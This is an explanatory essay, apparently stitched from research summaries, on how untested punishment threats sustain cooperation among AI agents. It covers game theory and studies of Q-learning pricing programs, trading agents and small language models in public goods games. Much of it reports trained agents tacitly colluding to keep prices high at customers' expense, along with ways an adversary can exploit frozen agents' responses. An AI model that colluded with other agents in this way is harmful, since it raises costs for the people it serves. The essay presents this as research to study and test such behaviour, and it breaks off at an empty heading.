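# Cooperation among AI agents that rests on untested threats

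## How can a punishment that is never used hold up cooperation?

Agents that could gain by cheating one another often cooperate anyway, because each expects the others to punish it if it cheats. If this expectation deters everyone, nobody cheats and nobody punishes, so both the agents and outside observers see only cooperation. The punishment is a *latent threat*, meaning a response to cheating that agents expect, or that observers suppose they expect, but that no one has carried out.

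Economists and political scientists worked out how such threats operate among firms, states and people. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are programs that act with some independence on someone's behalf, for instance by setting prices or bargaining with other programs. Developers typically train an agent with one set of partners and release it among another. Whether it keeps cooperating depends on why it cooperated before, and a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence about that.

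### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and each receives a payoff that depends on both choices:

| Payoff to the player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). Two players who meet once and care only about their own payoffs will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

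Repeating the game changes the players' incentives, because each can make its later moves depend on what the other does now. Suppose that after every round the same two players meet again with probability δ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that this probability is commonly called the "shadow of the future", and that the mathematics hardly changes if δ is a discount on later payoffs instead. In both cases, δ is the weight a player puts on the future. A *trigger strategy* cooperates until the partner defects and then punishes, either for a time or forever. The harshest version, *grim trigger*, responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round.

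Consider a player whose partner follows grim trigger. If the player always cooperates, it earns 3 in every round, which adds up to 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). If it cheats now, it earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and hence

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

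At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14, but at δ = 0.4 cheating is worth more, about 5.7 compared with 5. The punishment payoff of 1 matters a great deal even though neither player ever receives it if both keep cooperating. If a cheater could count on 2 a round afterwards instead, the threshold for δ above which cooperation is worth more would rise from one half to two thirds.

Reaching the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who defect in every round are also in equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. By their seventh game, 49 per cent of people opened with cooperation where the weight on the future was high enough for grim trigger to sustain it, compared with 14 per cent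 where it was not. So about half opened with defection even where the threat could have protected them if they cooperated.

Part of the explanation is doubt about the partner. The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the partner is certain to play grim trigger, but a player who cooperates with a constant defector gets 0 in the first round. If a player thinks grim trigger and constant defection are equally likely, δ must be at least 0.6 for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. At δ = 0.75, a one-in-five chance of meeting grim trigger is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating made sense even for a player with considerable doubt about the partner.

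### Threats that nobody would carry out

Game theorists call a situation *on the path* if it arises when everyone follows the equilibrium, and *off the path* if it arises only after someone departs from it. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* that an equilibrium is a full set of strategies covering both kinds of situation, with a response to every deviation, and that a threat influences behaviour "even if it is never used".

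A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Such an equilibrium can rest on a threat that a player would not carry out, as Rasmusen shows with a firm that is considering whether to enter a monopolist's market. If the newcomer stays out, it earns nothing and the incumbent earns 300. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which leaves the newcomer with 40 and the incumbent with 50, or start a price war, which leaves the newcomer with −10 and the incumbent with 0. Suppose the incumbent plans to fight and the newcomer stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the newcomer would lose 10 by entering, and the incumbent can't gain by changing a plan it never has to carry out. But if the newcomer did enter, the incumbent would share the market, since it would earn 50 by sharing and 0 by fighting.

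The economist Reinhard Selten proposed the standard remedy in 1965, according to the encyclopedia article *Subgame Perfection*. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if its strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played as a game of its own, including the parts that the players never reach. The plan to fight fails this requirement just after entry. Only a *credible threat* meets it, meaning one that the player who made it would still choose to carry out when the time came.

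In Rasmusen's example, the incumbent is indifferent between planning to fight and planning to share as long as entry is certain not to happen. If entry has even a small probability, perhaps because a rival might misjudge, the incumbent strictly prefers to share, which breaks the equilibrium. A bad plan does its owner no harm if it never comes into play, so the owner has no incentive to improve it.

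Grim trigger passes Selten's test. Once someone has cheated, each player expects the other to defect for ever, and against a constant defector, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. The better-known *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, does not pass in general. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake, the other retaliates, and they then take turns exploiting each other for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the injured player would have done better to cooperate unconditionally. With the payoffs above, retaliating yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while cooperating yields 3 every time. Cooperating is therefore better whenever δ exceeds two thirds, so a tit-for-tat player that patient would prefer to drop its own threat.

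Even grim trigger's threat is less credible than passing Selten's test implies. The punishment leaves both players with 1 a round when they could have 3, so both would gain if they agreed to forget the offence and start again. Selten's test doesn't cover this possibility because it checks only changes of plan by one player at a time. Game theorists call this renegotiation, and a player who expects it has less reason to fear being punished for cheating.

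A threat that fails the test can sometimes become credible because of an earlier step. An incumbent that could commit itself to fighting would keep every rival out, and so would never have to fight. Rasmusen also describes lawsuits in which a trial would cost the plaintiff more than the expected award, so the threat to go to trial is a bluff. But if the plaintiff has already paid the lawyer a nonrefundable fee, going to trial costs nothing more, and the defendant has to take the threat seriously.

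### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Both of these equilibrium concepts assume that players are right about one another's strategies. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) relaxed this assumption. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens on the path. Beliefs about what would happen off the path may be false. Since play never leaves the path, no player sees anything that contradicts them.

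With δ = 0.9 again, two agents might each cooperate unconditionally but believe that the other plays grim trigger. Each thinks that cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, and each sees its partner cooperate every round, as it expected. In fact, either could have defected forever and collected 5 a round, worth 50 in total. The threat that deters them does not exist, which is a different defect from that of the incumbent's threat to fight. Selten asked whether a player would have reason to carry out the punishment in its strategy, but here neither strategy contains a punishment.

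The belief does not have to be firm either. Suppose an agent that maximises its expected payoff is unsure whether its partner plays grim trigger or never punishes at all. Cooperating gives it a certain 30, while defecting gives it 14 if its partner punishes and 50 if not. The agent will cooperate as long as it puts the chance of punishment above about 56 per cent, and so it will never find out whether its partner would have punished it. The book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* makes the general point that people learn passively from the consequences of what they do, but have to experiment to learn the consequences of what they do not do. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls false beliefs about off-path play "superstitions", which may persist indefinitely because acting on them produces no evidence against them.

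An agent that knows its partner's payoffs can judge whether the partner would gain from carrying out a punishment, which limits how wrong its beliefs about the threat can plausibly be. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refined self-confirming equilibrium so that players use what they know of opponents' payoffs when they form beliefs about off-path play. A newcomer who knows that a price war would cost the incumbent 50, for example, has grounds to doubt that the incumbent would start one. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program will often lack that sort of knowledge. Theorists have also looked for conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium must lead to the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved one of the theorems in the 1993 paper with a counterexample. Such a theorem would offer no reassurance about the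 two deluded cooperators above, because their outcome already matches that of two genuine grim triggers and only their responses to cheating differ.

A trained program's "beliefs" are the estimates of future payoff that lead it to choose one action over another. Like a person's beliefs, these estimates can be wrong about what would happen off the path of actual play. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) offers self-confirming equilibrium as an interpretation of how its simulated pricing agents behaved. In the paper's account, they kept prices high because neither agent ever tried the deviations that would have been profitable.

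Some safeguards avoid this problem because they don't rely on expected punishment. *Deterrence by denial* prevents a violation by making it fail. For example, an escrow service that releases neither party's goods until both have delivered removes the payoff of 5, so a player that withholds its share gains nothing, whether or not anyone would retaliate. A safeguard that only reduced the cheater's payoff from 5 to 3.5 would still lower the threshold for δ from 0.5 to 0.2. Such safeguards may also be untested, but their owners can usually try them out in private, whereas a threat to punish is tested only when somebody cheats or convincingly seems to.

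### Four populations that look alike

The difficulty is that several quite different groups of agents behave identically while all goes well. Four of them matter most.

| Population | What keeps its members cooperating | What happens at the first violation |
|---|---|---|
| Punishers | Each would punish a cheat, and the others expect it to | The victim retaliates and the violator loses by it; onlookers see their expectation borne out |
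| Bluffers | Each lets the others expect a punishment that it would not choose to carry out | The victim backs down and goes on cooperating; the violator and any onlookers learn that the threat was empty |
| Mistaken believers | Each expects a punishment that nobody has prepared | The violator keeps its gain; members that see this lose their belief, and with it their reason not to cheat |
| Agents that never consider cheating | Cheating does not figure among the actions they weigh | The victim has no settled response, and may go on cooperating or act erratically; the others do not copy the violator unless they learn to |

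All four hypotheses yield the same record until that first violation. Another round of cooperation is equally likely under each, so watching for longer does not change the odds between them. A slip or an accident would help tell them apart.

The consequences for a violator differ widely. At δ = 0.9, cheating once against a grim trigger leaves the violator with a total payoff of 14, while a violator among agents that always back down can keep cheating and get 50. Mistaken believers are probably the most fragile of the four if they can observe one another, since a single unpunished violation shows every witness that cheating can go unpunished. Bluffers face a similar risk, and each also has reason to suspect the others because it knows that its own threat is empty.

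Punishers can be riskier partners than more forgiving agents, because grim trigger does not distinguish an accident from a betrayal. After one mistaken move, both players get 1 a round from then on. Among agents that never consider cheating, the victim of the same mistake loses 3 in one round and then cooperation continues. However, these agents have no defence against deliberate exploitation, while grim punishers mostly do. Actual groups may well contain both types, in which case what happens first after a violation depends on which type the violator targets.

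An agent can find out which population it faces only by provoking it, which can end cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a tit-for-tat player can never distinguish between two strategies that won't defect first, because it never gives them cause to respond differently. It also describes a computer tournament in which one entrant, Li, wanted his program to identify each opponent early and then play the best reply. A sequence of three moves that opened with a defection could have identified any opponent from a list of familiar strategies, but the defection would have destroyed any chance of cooperating with grim trigger. Li instead used six rounds of tit for tat, which revealed less about the opponent but carried less risk of ending cooperation, and his entry won.

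Developers can't count on training to have tested how an agent responds to cheating, because training corrects a response only when the situation that calls for it comes up, and agents that have learned to cooperate hardly ever cheat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that in their simulations, as random trial moves taper off, responses to situations off the usual path keep their arbitrary starting values or are based on only a handful of samples.

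### What deployment adds

After release, an agent meets partners it did not train with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso distinguish a strategy that an agent carries with it from a convention that exists only between one pair of agents. The two can produce the same behaviour during training. A new partner, even one trained in an identical way, may create situations that the old partner never did, and the agent then relies on responses that training never corrected.

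Strangers are also generally less likely to meet again. If two agents have only a one-in-ten chance of meeting again, δ for that pair is 0.1, far below the threshold. No punishment the victim alone could inflict would then make cheating unprofitable, so the punishment has to come from others who hear about the offence. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveys models of this problem and stresses that the scope of cooperation depends on how agents interact, what information they receive, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

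Some of the new partners may be hostile. An adversary searches for weak spots in an agent's responses, which an accident would hit only by chance, and chooses the violation that gains it the most. Its payoffs may also fall outside the range the threat was designed for. If cheating yields 9 rather than 5, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A partner that plans to cheat once and leave effectively has a δ of zero, so grim trigger does not deter it.

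Developers often freeze an agent's policy before release, so that it stops learning. An agent with a fixed rule of punishment will then punish even when doing so no longer benefits it, like an incumbent firm that has committed itself to fighting new entrants. This deters only partners that know about the rule. An agent without such a rule will not learn one after its first loss, and a violation that succeeds against one copy of a policy is likely to succeed against the others. Agents built on language models are a partial exception, because they can respond to the record of the current exchange without any change to the underlying model. In most cases, though, nobody has yet seen how they respond to reading that a partner has cheated.

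## Do trained agents that cooperate really hold a punishment in reserve?

The best evidence comes from simulated markets, where researchers can make a trained agent cheat and watch how its partner responds. Two sellers that both charge a high price are cooperating in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense. Either could earn more for a while by undercutting the other. Economists usually call this collusion only if the threat of punishment keeps prices high, since sellers may also charge high prices because they never learned that a lower price would be more profitable.

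### Forcing one agent to cheat

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of pricing programs with Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from taking that action in that situation. After every move, the program updates only the cell it has just used. Here, the situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous period, and each seller had 15 possible prices, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs started by choosing prices at random, then did so less and less often, until each nearly always picked the price with the highest estimate. Training stopped once neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods.

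Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. Yet in the setting the researchers examined most closely, the pairs earned on average 85 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition.

The researchers then ran a *forced-deviation test*. They overrode one program for a single period, made it charge whatever price would earn it the most in that period, and then let it return to its learned policy. The rival, which followed its own learned policy throughout, responded by cutting its price. Both prices then climbed back to where they had been, usually within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for instance, the rival dropped to about 1.54 however large the first program's cut had been. Cheating typically reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per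 cent of cases.

The loss was one reason to read the drop and recovery as punishment and forgiveness. Another was that after a small cut, both prices fell below the level of the cut. Calvano and colleagues argued that a system sliding back to its resting point would not overshoot like this. They also found that across their training settings, harsher responses went with higher profits from collusion, with a correlation of 0.76. When they took away the programs' memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared. The extra profit also fell to 16 per cent when they lowered the weight on the future from 0.95 to 0.35, although this change affects how fast the programs learn as well as how much future punishment matters to their choices.

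Later researchers have built on this reading. For example, *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) uses it as the starting point for a training method that removes retaliation.

### Does the response look like a punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and froze their policies before testing them. Cooperation averaged 0.67 on a collusion index that is 0 at the competitive price of about 1.47 and 1 at the monopoly price of about 1.93. The original pattern reappeared. When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both prices returned to their earlier course, after 4.7 periods on average. The dispute is therefore about what the pattern means, which five further checks help to assess.

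The most striking check forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. This helps the rival, yet in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival responded by dropping its own price, from about 1.78 to 1.51, and the same recovery followed. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this in the same market. A rival's price drop is therefore not evidence that it can recognise cheating, though the result does not rule out punishment, since a rule could in theory punish any departure from the usual price, in either direction. A new partner that tried to be more cooperative than the old one could set off the same price war.

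Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each agent with a scripted grim trigger, starting from cooperative prices. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77 per cent) undercut it within four periods, setting off a permanent price war. Against nine scripted opponents, the collusion index averaged only 0.155. These results are strong evidence that the agents were not responding to the prospect of punishment by an unfamiliar partner. They are weaker evidence about whether the agents would punish a cheat themselves, since an agent may retaliate against others and still be bad at anticipating retaliation.

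Each agent's responses were only weakly related to the price that would maximise its profit for one period. The rank correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. This check is the least informative of the five, because an agent that punishes need not follow that price, and one playing grim trigger, for example, would not.

The fourth check shows why prices recover. Once both policies are frozen, each pair of prices determines the next, and since there are only 225 pairs, every sequence must end in a fixed point or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, all 225 starting points led to the same fixed point or cycle, so prices return to it after a disturbance, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues had reported much the same for 92 per cent of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Tables filled with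 random numbers also brought prices back in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs, but took about 14 steps instead of 5.

Agents that punish and then forgive would also bring prices back from any starting point, so the single end point doesn't rule out punishment. But it does make the recovery much weaker evidence for punishment. The overshooting argument is weaker too, because it assumes that the system moves smoothly. An agent whose table has unreliable entries for rare situations can jump to a lower price without any rule behind the jump.

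Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing policies by hand in a table of the same size. One charged the competitive price until its rival stopped undercutting it, then returned to cooperating. The other charged the competitive price permanently once it had been undercut. Both worked as intended, so the agents' simple design does not explain why training failed to produce such clean rules.

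### A better way to cheat

None of these checks changes the finding that the forced cheat lost money. In the new population, too, a one-period undercut did not pay in 946 of 1,024 pairs, or 92 per cent. But this tests only a simple form of cheating, in which the agent undercuts once and then returns to its old habits.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose a partner answers a defection by defecting once, and then cooperates again whatever the other player did in the meantime. With δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 to the player. Defecting once and then cooperating yields 5, then 0, then 3 a round, which is worth 29.3, so the punishment seems to work. But a player that defects in every round gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which is worth about 31.1, so the threat should not deter a player that has worked out how the partner responds.

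When an agent's partner is frozen, the partner's reply to every pair of prices is known, so the most profitable sequence of prices for the agent can be computed exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for all 2,048 agents. The best deviation raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average and by 93.7 per cent at most. Only 124 agents had nothing to gain from deviating, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

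This seems to contradict the 2020 paper, in which about half of the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium along the usual path of prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that an opponent, however smart, would have very little scope to exploit the trained programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two papers measured different things. They read the earlier procedure as letting an agent change one move and then assuming it would return to its learned policy, while their own calculation lets the agent keep deviating.

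If they are right, the figures can be reconciled. Calvano and colleagues put the average loss from a suboptimal choice at 0.2 per cent on the path, but 1.8 per cent across all 225 situations. With a weight of 0.95 on the future, a gain of 1.8 per cent at every step could add up to as much as 36 per cent (1.8 divided by 0.05). Small errors off the path are therefore consistent with a plan that gains 17.5 per cent.

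Differences in training also explain some of the gap. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million steps, with regular restarts, rather than until their policies settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs using the original stopping rule. The one-period undercut was unprofitable in all five, but the best deviation still gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but longer training evidently does not always eliminate it.

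The threat in these pairs deters clumsy cheating, but a skilled cheat still profits. The partners never discover this, but an adversary could if it had a copy of the policy or enough time to try different prices.

### The arrangement belongs to the pair

A *rematching test* pairs agents that trained separately to see what each carries over from its training. Calvano and colleagues ran one in which the agents kept learning. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way as the new partners adapted to each other. The recovery took less than a tenth of the original training time, which was still tens of thousands of periods.

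Collusion does not recover when learning is switched off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made 2,000 random pairings of agents across their training runs, and the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Prices were below the competitive level in 7.4 per cent of the new pairings. Eschenbaum and colleagues had earlier seen a similar collapse in a version of the market with 20 prices.

Newly paired agents did no better when their original pairs had settled on the same price, with an index of 0.138, so the problem was not simply that they were used to different prices. They lacked a matching set of responses for getting back to that price from an unfamiliar starting point. In the new pairings, a forced price cut barely stood out from the ordinary fluctuations, and there was no stable high price left for a punishment to protect.

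For agents of this kind, then, cooperation during training is almost no help in predicting what will happen with an agent they didn't train with. Cooperation also failed in a different way from the one the theory of empty threats would suggest. It collapsed without either agent setting out to cheat, because each agent's normal behaviour already differed from what the other was used to.

### Trading agents that make cheating costly

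A study of more sophisticated agents suggests the opposite. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained ten pairs of neural networks to sell shares. Each agent had to sell 100 units within ten periods, and every sale pushed down the price for both. An agent gains by selling ahead of its partner, but if both hurry, both do worse. All ten pairs learned to hold back, and their costs were lower than in the competitive equilibrium but higher than under full cooperation.

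To find a profitable way of cheating, the researchers trained a new agent against a seller that always followed the average learned schedule. The new agent did better by departing from that schedule. The researchers then forced one agent in each original pair to make the new agent's first trade, and let it follow its own policy again afterward. Its partner could see the price but not the trade, and responded by selling faster in periods 2 to 5. This lowered the price while the cheating agent still had shares to sell.

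Cheating left an agent better off when the partner kept to its usual schedule after the same forced trade. But with this response, the cheating agent lost more than it gained in all 10,000 cases, which came from ten pairs, two choices of cheat and 500 test episodes for each combination.

The evidence is weaker than the number of cases implies. Koulouris and Campajola set random price movements almost to zero, so the 500 episodes for each pair were practically identical. The twenty cases come from ten independent training runs, each tested in both directions. Twenty out of twenty is still a consistent result, but it shows how the agents behave in a market where they can detect cheating almost perfectly from the price. With more noise, an agent could mistake bad luck for cheating, or miss the cheating. The researchers name stronger noise and a broader range of deviations as questions for future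 work.

The threat's credibility in Selten's sense is also doubtful. The punisher earned practically as much by responding as it would have by sticking to its schedule, but nearby schedules would have earned it more and hurt the cheat less. Because the agents remember nothing between episodes, a frozen punisher gains nothing later to make up for what it gives up. It punishes because its policy is fixed, and a partner that chose afresh after being cheated might well not punish.

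Records from training offer some support for deterrence. Opening trades like the tested one, and cases in which the partner answered by selling more, both became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then became rarer. Agents that tried cheating, met with retaliation and gave it up would produce this pattern. But the researchers also reduced the random variation in the agents' trades over the first three quarters of training, and that alone could have made unusual opening trades rarer.

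### Why the two results are compatible

The two teams' results largely agree on the test that both ran. When an agent was forced to cheat once and then returned to its usual behaviour, cheating was unprofitable in 92 per cent of the pricing pairs and in all ten trading pairs. Only Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best deviation against partners that react. Koulouris and Campajola optimised their deviation against a partner that could not react, and then used only its first trade. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent that planned for the faster selling could gain by cheating.

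The agents also differ in how they learn. A Q-learning program updates each cell of its table separately, so what it learns about one price cut doesn't carry over to a slightly larger one. A neural network adjusts its responses to similar situations together, so it may respond sensibly to a cheat slightly different from any it has met. Memory could matter too. The pricing programs stored only the last pair of prices, so once both prices were low they had no record of who had started the price war. The trading agents had the whole price history of the episode and their own past trades. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time while applying the same full set of tests, so it is unclear which matters most.

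### Agents learn to answer what their partners did

The closest thing to an independent check of the audit is Tran and Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), which appeared in the same month. They copied a running market, forced one agent to cheat in the copy, and compared the two versions, using the same random draws in both so that any difference had to come from the cheating. They also allowed for price cuts that aren't punishment, since a seller that cares only about this period's profit will respond to a rival's cut with one 0.29 to 0.44 times as large.

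Q-learning programs in the pricing game responded to a cheat by cutting their prices 1.3 times as much as the cheat had, and the cheat lost money. This supports Calvano and colleagues on the one-period test. But the same type of program, trained to trade in a financial market, did not react to cheating, and cheating on it was profitable. These traders held back almost as much as a cartel would because random price movements had made bold orders look bad early in training, and the programs had stopped trying them. Whether Q-learning programs punish cheating therefore depends on the market.

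Tran and Yu examined only one-period deviations and did not repeat the best-deviation calculation. Their most useful experiment varied the training partner. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for profitable choices, to train small language models to set prices. Some models trained against tit for tat, and others against a rival that often undercut them. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

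| | Trained against tit for tat | Trained against a frequent cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Profit when paired with a copy (competition = 1) | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Response to a 10 per cent price cut | None | Matches it in full |
| Effect of the cut on the cheat, in periods of competitive profit | Gains 0.39 | Loses 0.18 |
| Training runs with this outcome | 3 of 3 | 4 of 9 |

The models trained against tit for tat are an experimental example of the mistaken believers described earlier. Each had learned that undercutting brings retaliation, which was true of its training partner, and behaved as if the same were true of its copy, which would have done nothing. Tit for tat never cuts its price first, so these models had no chance to learn how to respond to a cut. The other group had many chances to learn this, but the two groups' profits did not reveal the difference.

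Even the models that did retaliate offered little protection against undercutting. Their copies could profit from price cuts of up to 5 per cent, though cuts of 20 per cent lost money. In two of the nine runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war without any outside intervention. Models that trained only against copies of themselves learned to charge a fixed markup and ignored their rivals.

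A harsher punishment, a price war, would have worked better against the frequent cheat, which stopped cheating for ten periods if the model started one. None of the models learned to start price wars unaided. In each of the nine runs, the model tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses, too rarely for the reward to take effect. When the researchers inserted price wars into training, the models learned to use them, but in three of four runs they did so only in situations like those they had practised in. An agent that has learned a punishment in one setting may therefore not use it when someone cheats in another.

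### What a test of deterrence needs

If an agent is forced to cheat and its partner then lowers its price, that is some evidence of deterrence, but not enough. The response has to be stronger than it would be if the partner were only protecting its immediate profit, as Tran and Yu required. It also helps to force the agent to make a harmless or generous move, as in the price-rise check. If the partner responds the same way, it may be reacting to surprise rather than to cheating, and agents that deal with it will suffer for honest mistakes and generosity.

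The test then has to look for the best way to cheat, including small violations, repeated ones, and plans that take the punishment into account. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, partly do this with simulated power generators. One generator permanently switches to making whatever bid would earn it the most in the current period, given its rivals' latest bids, while the rivals continue to act as trained. This generator keeps cheating but doesn't plan ahead, so it can still miss a profitable deviation.

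The exact calculation is feasible for a small table, but for a large neural network, researchers would usually have to train an adversary against the frozen agent. If the adversary finds a way to profit, the threat has failed, but if it doesn't, a better adversary still might.

Testers also need to pair the agents with strangers, since a punishment that works only within the original pair will not protect an agent after release. They must also show that the partner cooperates because it would be punished for cheating. One way is to remove the punishment and let the partner keep learning. If it still cooperates after trying the alternatives, something other than the threat was sustaining cooperation.

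## Do language-model agents punish those who cheat?

The pricing and trading programs started with no information about punishment, so they could learn to respond to cheating only by trial and error. A large language model, by contrast, is trained to continue text that includes laws, novels, game theory textbooks and reports of the very experiments that researchers now run on it. To make an agent, a developer gives the model a description of a situation, and software turns the model's written reply into a move. Such an agent may be able to explain why groups punish cheats, but that doesn't show whether it would accept a loss to punish one.

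An agent might do three separate things: announce a sanction, which requires no sacrifice; choose to impose it when doing so does require one; and aim it at whoever cheated. An agent that announces sanctions but never imposes them is one of the bluffers described earlier. An agent that imposes sanctions but aims them badly may be worse than one that never punishes, because it makes cooperating as dangerous as cheating.

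### What a sanction costs

A two-player prisoner's dilemma is poorly suited to studying these differences. A player can punish only its partner, and only by defecting, which earns more in that round anyway. Researchers therefore often use a public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens. A player that keeps its 20 while the other three contribute fully ends with 44. Benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing one's share is called *free riding*.

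In the version with punishment, players see each other's contributions and can then pay one token to remove three from any other player. Free riding gained 12 tokens in the example, so the other three players can cancel that gain by spending only four tokens between them. But a player that cares only about its own payoff would rather leave the others to pay. In a round that everyone knows is the last, it would pay nothing, because no later cooperation could repay it. The threat therefore fails Selten's test. People punish anyway, and in the benchmark experiments used here, they contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round when punishment was available.

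### Small models often punish the wrong players

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game for ten rounds with six sizes of the publicly downloadable Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The last column below gives the extra punishment a player received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive figure means that players who contributed more were punished more.

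| Parameters | Final-round contribution, no punishment | Final-round contribution, with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
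| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

With punishment, contributions were slightly lower at every model size, while people's were about 12 tokens higher. The gap is partly due to people having more room to increase their contributions, which decline by about 0.91 tokens a round without punishment. The models' contributions instead rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on size, and ended between 8 and 16 out of 20. Even the 32-billion model could not have gained a full 12 tokens. But all six models had room to contribute more when punishment was added, and they contributed slightly less.

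It is also unclear how much the agents knew about the threat. Teo's appendix prints the prompts, and none of the prompts asking for a contribution mentions a punishment stage. If the agents in the punishment condition read the same text, they could have noticed sanctions only as an unexplained fall in their earnings, so the threat of sanctions couldn't have deterred them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether these models choose and aim sanctions than about whether sanctions deter them.

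Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest clearly punished low contributors more. Some people also punish generous players. One explanation is revenge, as free riders who have lost tokens may retaliate against the players they think punished them. Teo found no sign of this in the models. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. The agents with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters already targeted high contributors in the first round, before they had any punishment to avenge.

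The lack of revenge may be due more to the prompt than to the models, however. The printed request for a punishment decision lists only the current round's contributions, not whether anyone has punished the agent before, so the agent doesn't know of any punishment to avenge.

Teo also gives reasons for caution. All the models belong to one family and are small by current standards. The targeting changed direction with model size and varied substantially with the wording of the prompt. When the software could not find a number in an agent's reply, it recorded a punishment of zero. Teo expects this to have little effect on the targeting and retaliation figures because they are relative measures, but that seems too optimistic, since false zeros scattered at random would pull both figures towards zero.

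The effect of wording deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because a result found with one wording could easily fail to hold with another. Teo described the same sanction to four of the models as a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", and concluded that the sanction's cost, not its name, lowers contributions. Harsher words did not consistently lower contributions, but the 14-billion-parameter model's final-round contribution was 10.70 under "punishment" and 5.92 under "points", a larger difference than any change in the table. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more with a "fee" than with no sanction.

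Teo's broader theory is that these models recognise a kind of game and stick to the behaviour they associate with it, rather than working out how to behave from play. The 32-billion-parameter model did respond to some features of the game. When Teo told it what the others would contribute, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each token of theirs, much as people do. It also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round than when the game had a fixed end. Yet when the prompt announced the final round, it generally kept contributing as before. If Teo is right, such a model may cooperate more in the kinds of game that usually allow punishment, without checking whether anyone could still punish it.

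### Other models, same game

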